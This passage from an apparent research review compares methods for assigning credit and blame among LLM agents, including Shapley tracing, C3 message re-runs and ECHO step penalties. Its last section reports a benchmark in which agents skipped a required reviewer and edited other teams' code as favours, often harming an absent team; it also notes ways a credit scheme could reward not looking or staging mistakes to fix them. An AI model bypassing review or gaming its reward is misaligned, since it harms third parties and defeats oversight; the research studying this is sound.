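### Reading the shares off one run

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that needs only a single run of the team. A language model reads the record of that run and traces each scored part of the answer back to the statements that supported it. The traces show which sets of agents were enough to produce that part, and the Shapley value then divides the credit among the agents.

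For example, agent B finds the key evidence, C rephrases it, and E uses B's original version to write the answer. One route to the answer goes through B and E, and another through B, C and E. The method drops the second route because B and E are enough to produce the answer. B and E therefore get half the credit each, and C gets nothing. If we applied the method to the corridor, the sufficient sets would be A with B and A with C, which gives the familiar shares of 8, 2 and 2.

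In the first experiment, three agents worked separately on parts of 50 medical questions. The researchers compared each method's scores with exact Shapley values from running every group of agents:

| Method | Rank correlation with exact values | Error | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group of agents | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| One run, tracing the support | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
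| A language model's overall judgment | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |

The method needs 85.7% fewer calls than the exact calculation because it analyses one run instead of seven. The saving would grow with the size of the team, but the errors might grow too. This was also a favourable test because the agents didn't interact, and the theory guarantees that the method then matches the ordinary Shapley value if the tracing is correct.

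The second experiment used more complicated teams. These four teams summarised meetings, did calculations from tables, applied legal rules and answered medical safety questions. The researchers inserted false information into one agent's output at a time and measured how far the team's score fell. The average rank correlation between these falls and the Shapley values was 0.868 when the false information was moderately or seriously wrong, and 0.612 when it was only slightly wrong.

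Some agents contributed little to a normal answer but could ruin it if they went wrong. An agent's share of the credit for success is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it could cause. Removing one agent at a time failed to show the importance of two agents that supplied the same vital information, because the team needed only one of them. The same problem arose with B and C in the corridor.

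Several of the method's largest errors occurred in cases resembling harm. It sometimes got the sign wrong for scoring rules that deduct points, and sometimes divided penalties unevenly when several agents broke a requirement together. A single run also can't reveal a backup that never had to act. The experiments measured contributions to task scores but didn't use those measurements to train agents, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would make a good penalty for harm.

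### Replacing one message and running the team again

C3, a method from *The Trace Is the State* by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), re-runs the team, and they have used it in training. In its current version, C3 replaces a message and has the later agents respond afresh. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, instead describes it as a leave-one-out method that replaces a turn with a default and has a language model estimate what would have followed. Jiang and colleagues also describe it as leaving one message out, but with a fixed continuation replayed.

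At each point where an agent writes a message, C3 samples several alternatives from the same agent. It inserts each one into the conversation, lets the other agents continue to the end, and records the reward. The credit for an alternative is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives. The term "leave-one-out" refers only to this comparison.

C3 resembles the version of the difference penalty that subtracts an average over an agent's possible acts, except that C3 lets the other agents react. It would therefore penalize a robot for followers it drew into the corridor. But both methods miss an agent's contribution when several agents are each unnecessary, so with A and C parked, B's credit is 0 whatever B does.

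Chen and colleagues object to deleting an agent's message because the later agents then read something they might never see in practice. Deleting the message shifts all the credits at that point by the same amount, and more runs don't reduce the shift. The ranking of the alternatives stays the same, but comparisons between different agents can be wrong.

The re-run is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. This may be true of agents that only exchange text, but not of agents that change a database or send an email. Even with text alone, models that reread a saved conversation don't always return to precisely the state they were in. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) studies this difference and points out that earlier methods for assigning credit assumed it didn't exist.

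Each re-run also involves new random sampling from the language models, so C3 estimates how much a message changes the average result. This estimate is what is needed for training, but it doesn't establish what would have happened in the original run if the agent had written something else.

Longer chains of agents make the estimates less reliable. Chen and colleagues split the re-runs for the first message into two halves and checked whether both ranked the alternative messages in the same order. With four alternatives and four re-runs of each, the correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. In the ten-agent chain, the choice of first message had an effect on the final reward that was too small to distinguish from random variation.

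The experiments used a team of two small language models, one that planned a solution to a maths problem and one that wrote it out. After training with C3, the team solved 82.8% of the problems in the MATH500 test, compared with 74.5% after training with a method that gives every message in a run the same credit, and 69.3% with one that learns to predict each message's value. On GSM8K, an easier test, C3 tied with the equal-credit method at 93.4%. All the rewards were for correct answers to maths problems, so the results don't show whether C3 would reduce side effects.

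When re-running isn't possible, an agent may need a learned model of what would have happened. *Look Back* (2026) considers agents that each make their own choices but receive a reward that depends on everyone's choices. A counterfactual model can take the other agents' actual contributions as given and estimate only what this agent's choice changed. This removes the noise that an ordinary predictive model picks up from having to estimate those contributions, which grows with the number of agents.

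### Charging a shared mistake once

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, come closest to training a language model with shares of responsibility. Their method, ECHO, divides blame among the successive decisions of a single agent that uses software tools. They relate it to Chockler and Halpern's work but don't use the formula 1/(k + 1).

In the ECHO example, a user asks for a particular item and wants to pay only by gift card. The agent picks the wrong item at step 1, checks whether it is in stock at step 2, and continues at step 3 although the mistake is now visible. It switches to the right item at step 4, then pays by credit card at step 5. ECHO splits the penalty for the wrong item equally between steps 1 and 3, and gives step 5 a separate penalty for the wrong form of payment. Step 2 gets no penalty of its own because the agent couldn't yet have seen the mistake.

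Penalizing steps 1 and 3 in full would count the same mistake twice. Diao and colleagues choose equal shares as a neutral convention, because one can't tell from a single run how much each decision contributed. ECHO also limits the credit for step 4 to a fraction of the penalty for step 1, so the agent can't gain by making mistakes and then fixing them.

Like the degree of blame, ECHO scores a decision by what the agent could see at the time. On its own, this could reward an agent for not looking. If the agent had never opened the page that revealed the mistake, step 3 would not have been penalized either. ECHO reduces this risk by keeping the ordinary reward for completing the whole task, which the agent would still lose.

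The researchers trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and ECHO got the best score on five of six benchmarks at each size. On one benchmark, ToolSandbox, the smaller model scored 76.4% with ECHO, compared with 68.2% for the best alternative and 52.9% for the original model. These benchmarks measure how well an agent completes tasks. Some mistakes, such as a wrong payment, could harm a user, but the scores don't measure harm to anyone else.

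### Favours that harm somebody else

Language-model agents can cause that kind of harm together. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each agent could edit its own files but was supposed to ask a reviewer for changes to anyone else's. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often made the changes for each other as favours. They did so in 58.8% of runs across four models on FavorBench, the researchers' own benchmark. On tasks designed to contain a trap, 43.7% of completed favours harmed an absent team, although there was always a safe way to make the change.

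FavorBench doesn't assign each agent a share of this harm, but the measures in this comparison could. Suppose one agent, Alice, asks another, Bob, for a change, and Bob makes it in a way that breaks a third party's service. If Bob would not have made the change without being asked, both acts were necessary for the harm. The degree of responsibility and the difference penalty would then assign each agent the whole harm, while the Shapley and Banzhaf values would assign each agent half. If Bob acted without a request from Alice, all four measures would assign the harm only to Bob.

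Unlike the maths and tool-use tests, the benchmark also includes a measured harm to outsiders and a tested safe alternative to use as the default. A researcher could train copies of the same agents with each measure as the penalty, then compare how much harm the copies cause and how many of their own tasks they still complete.
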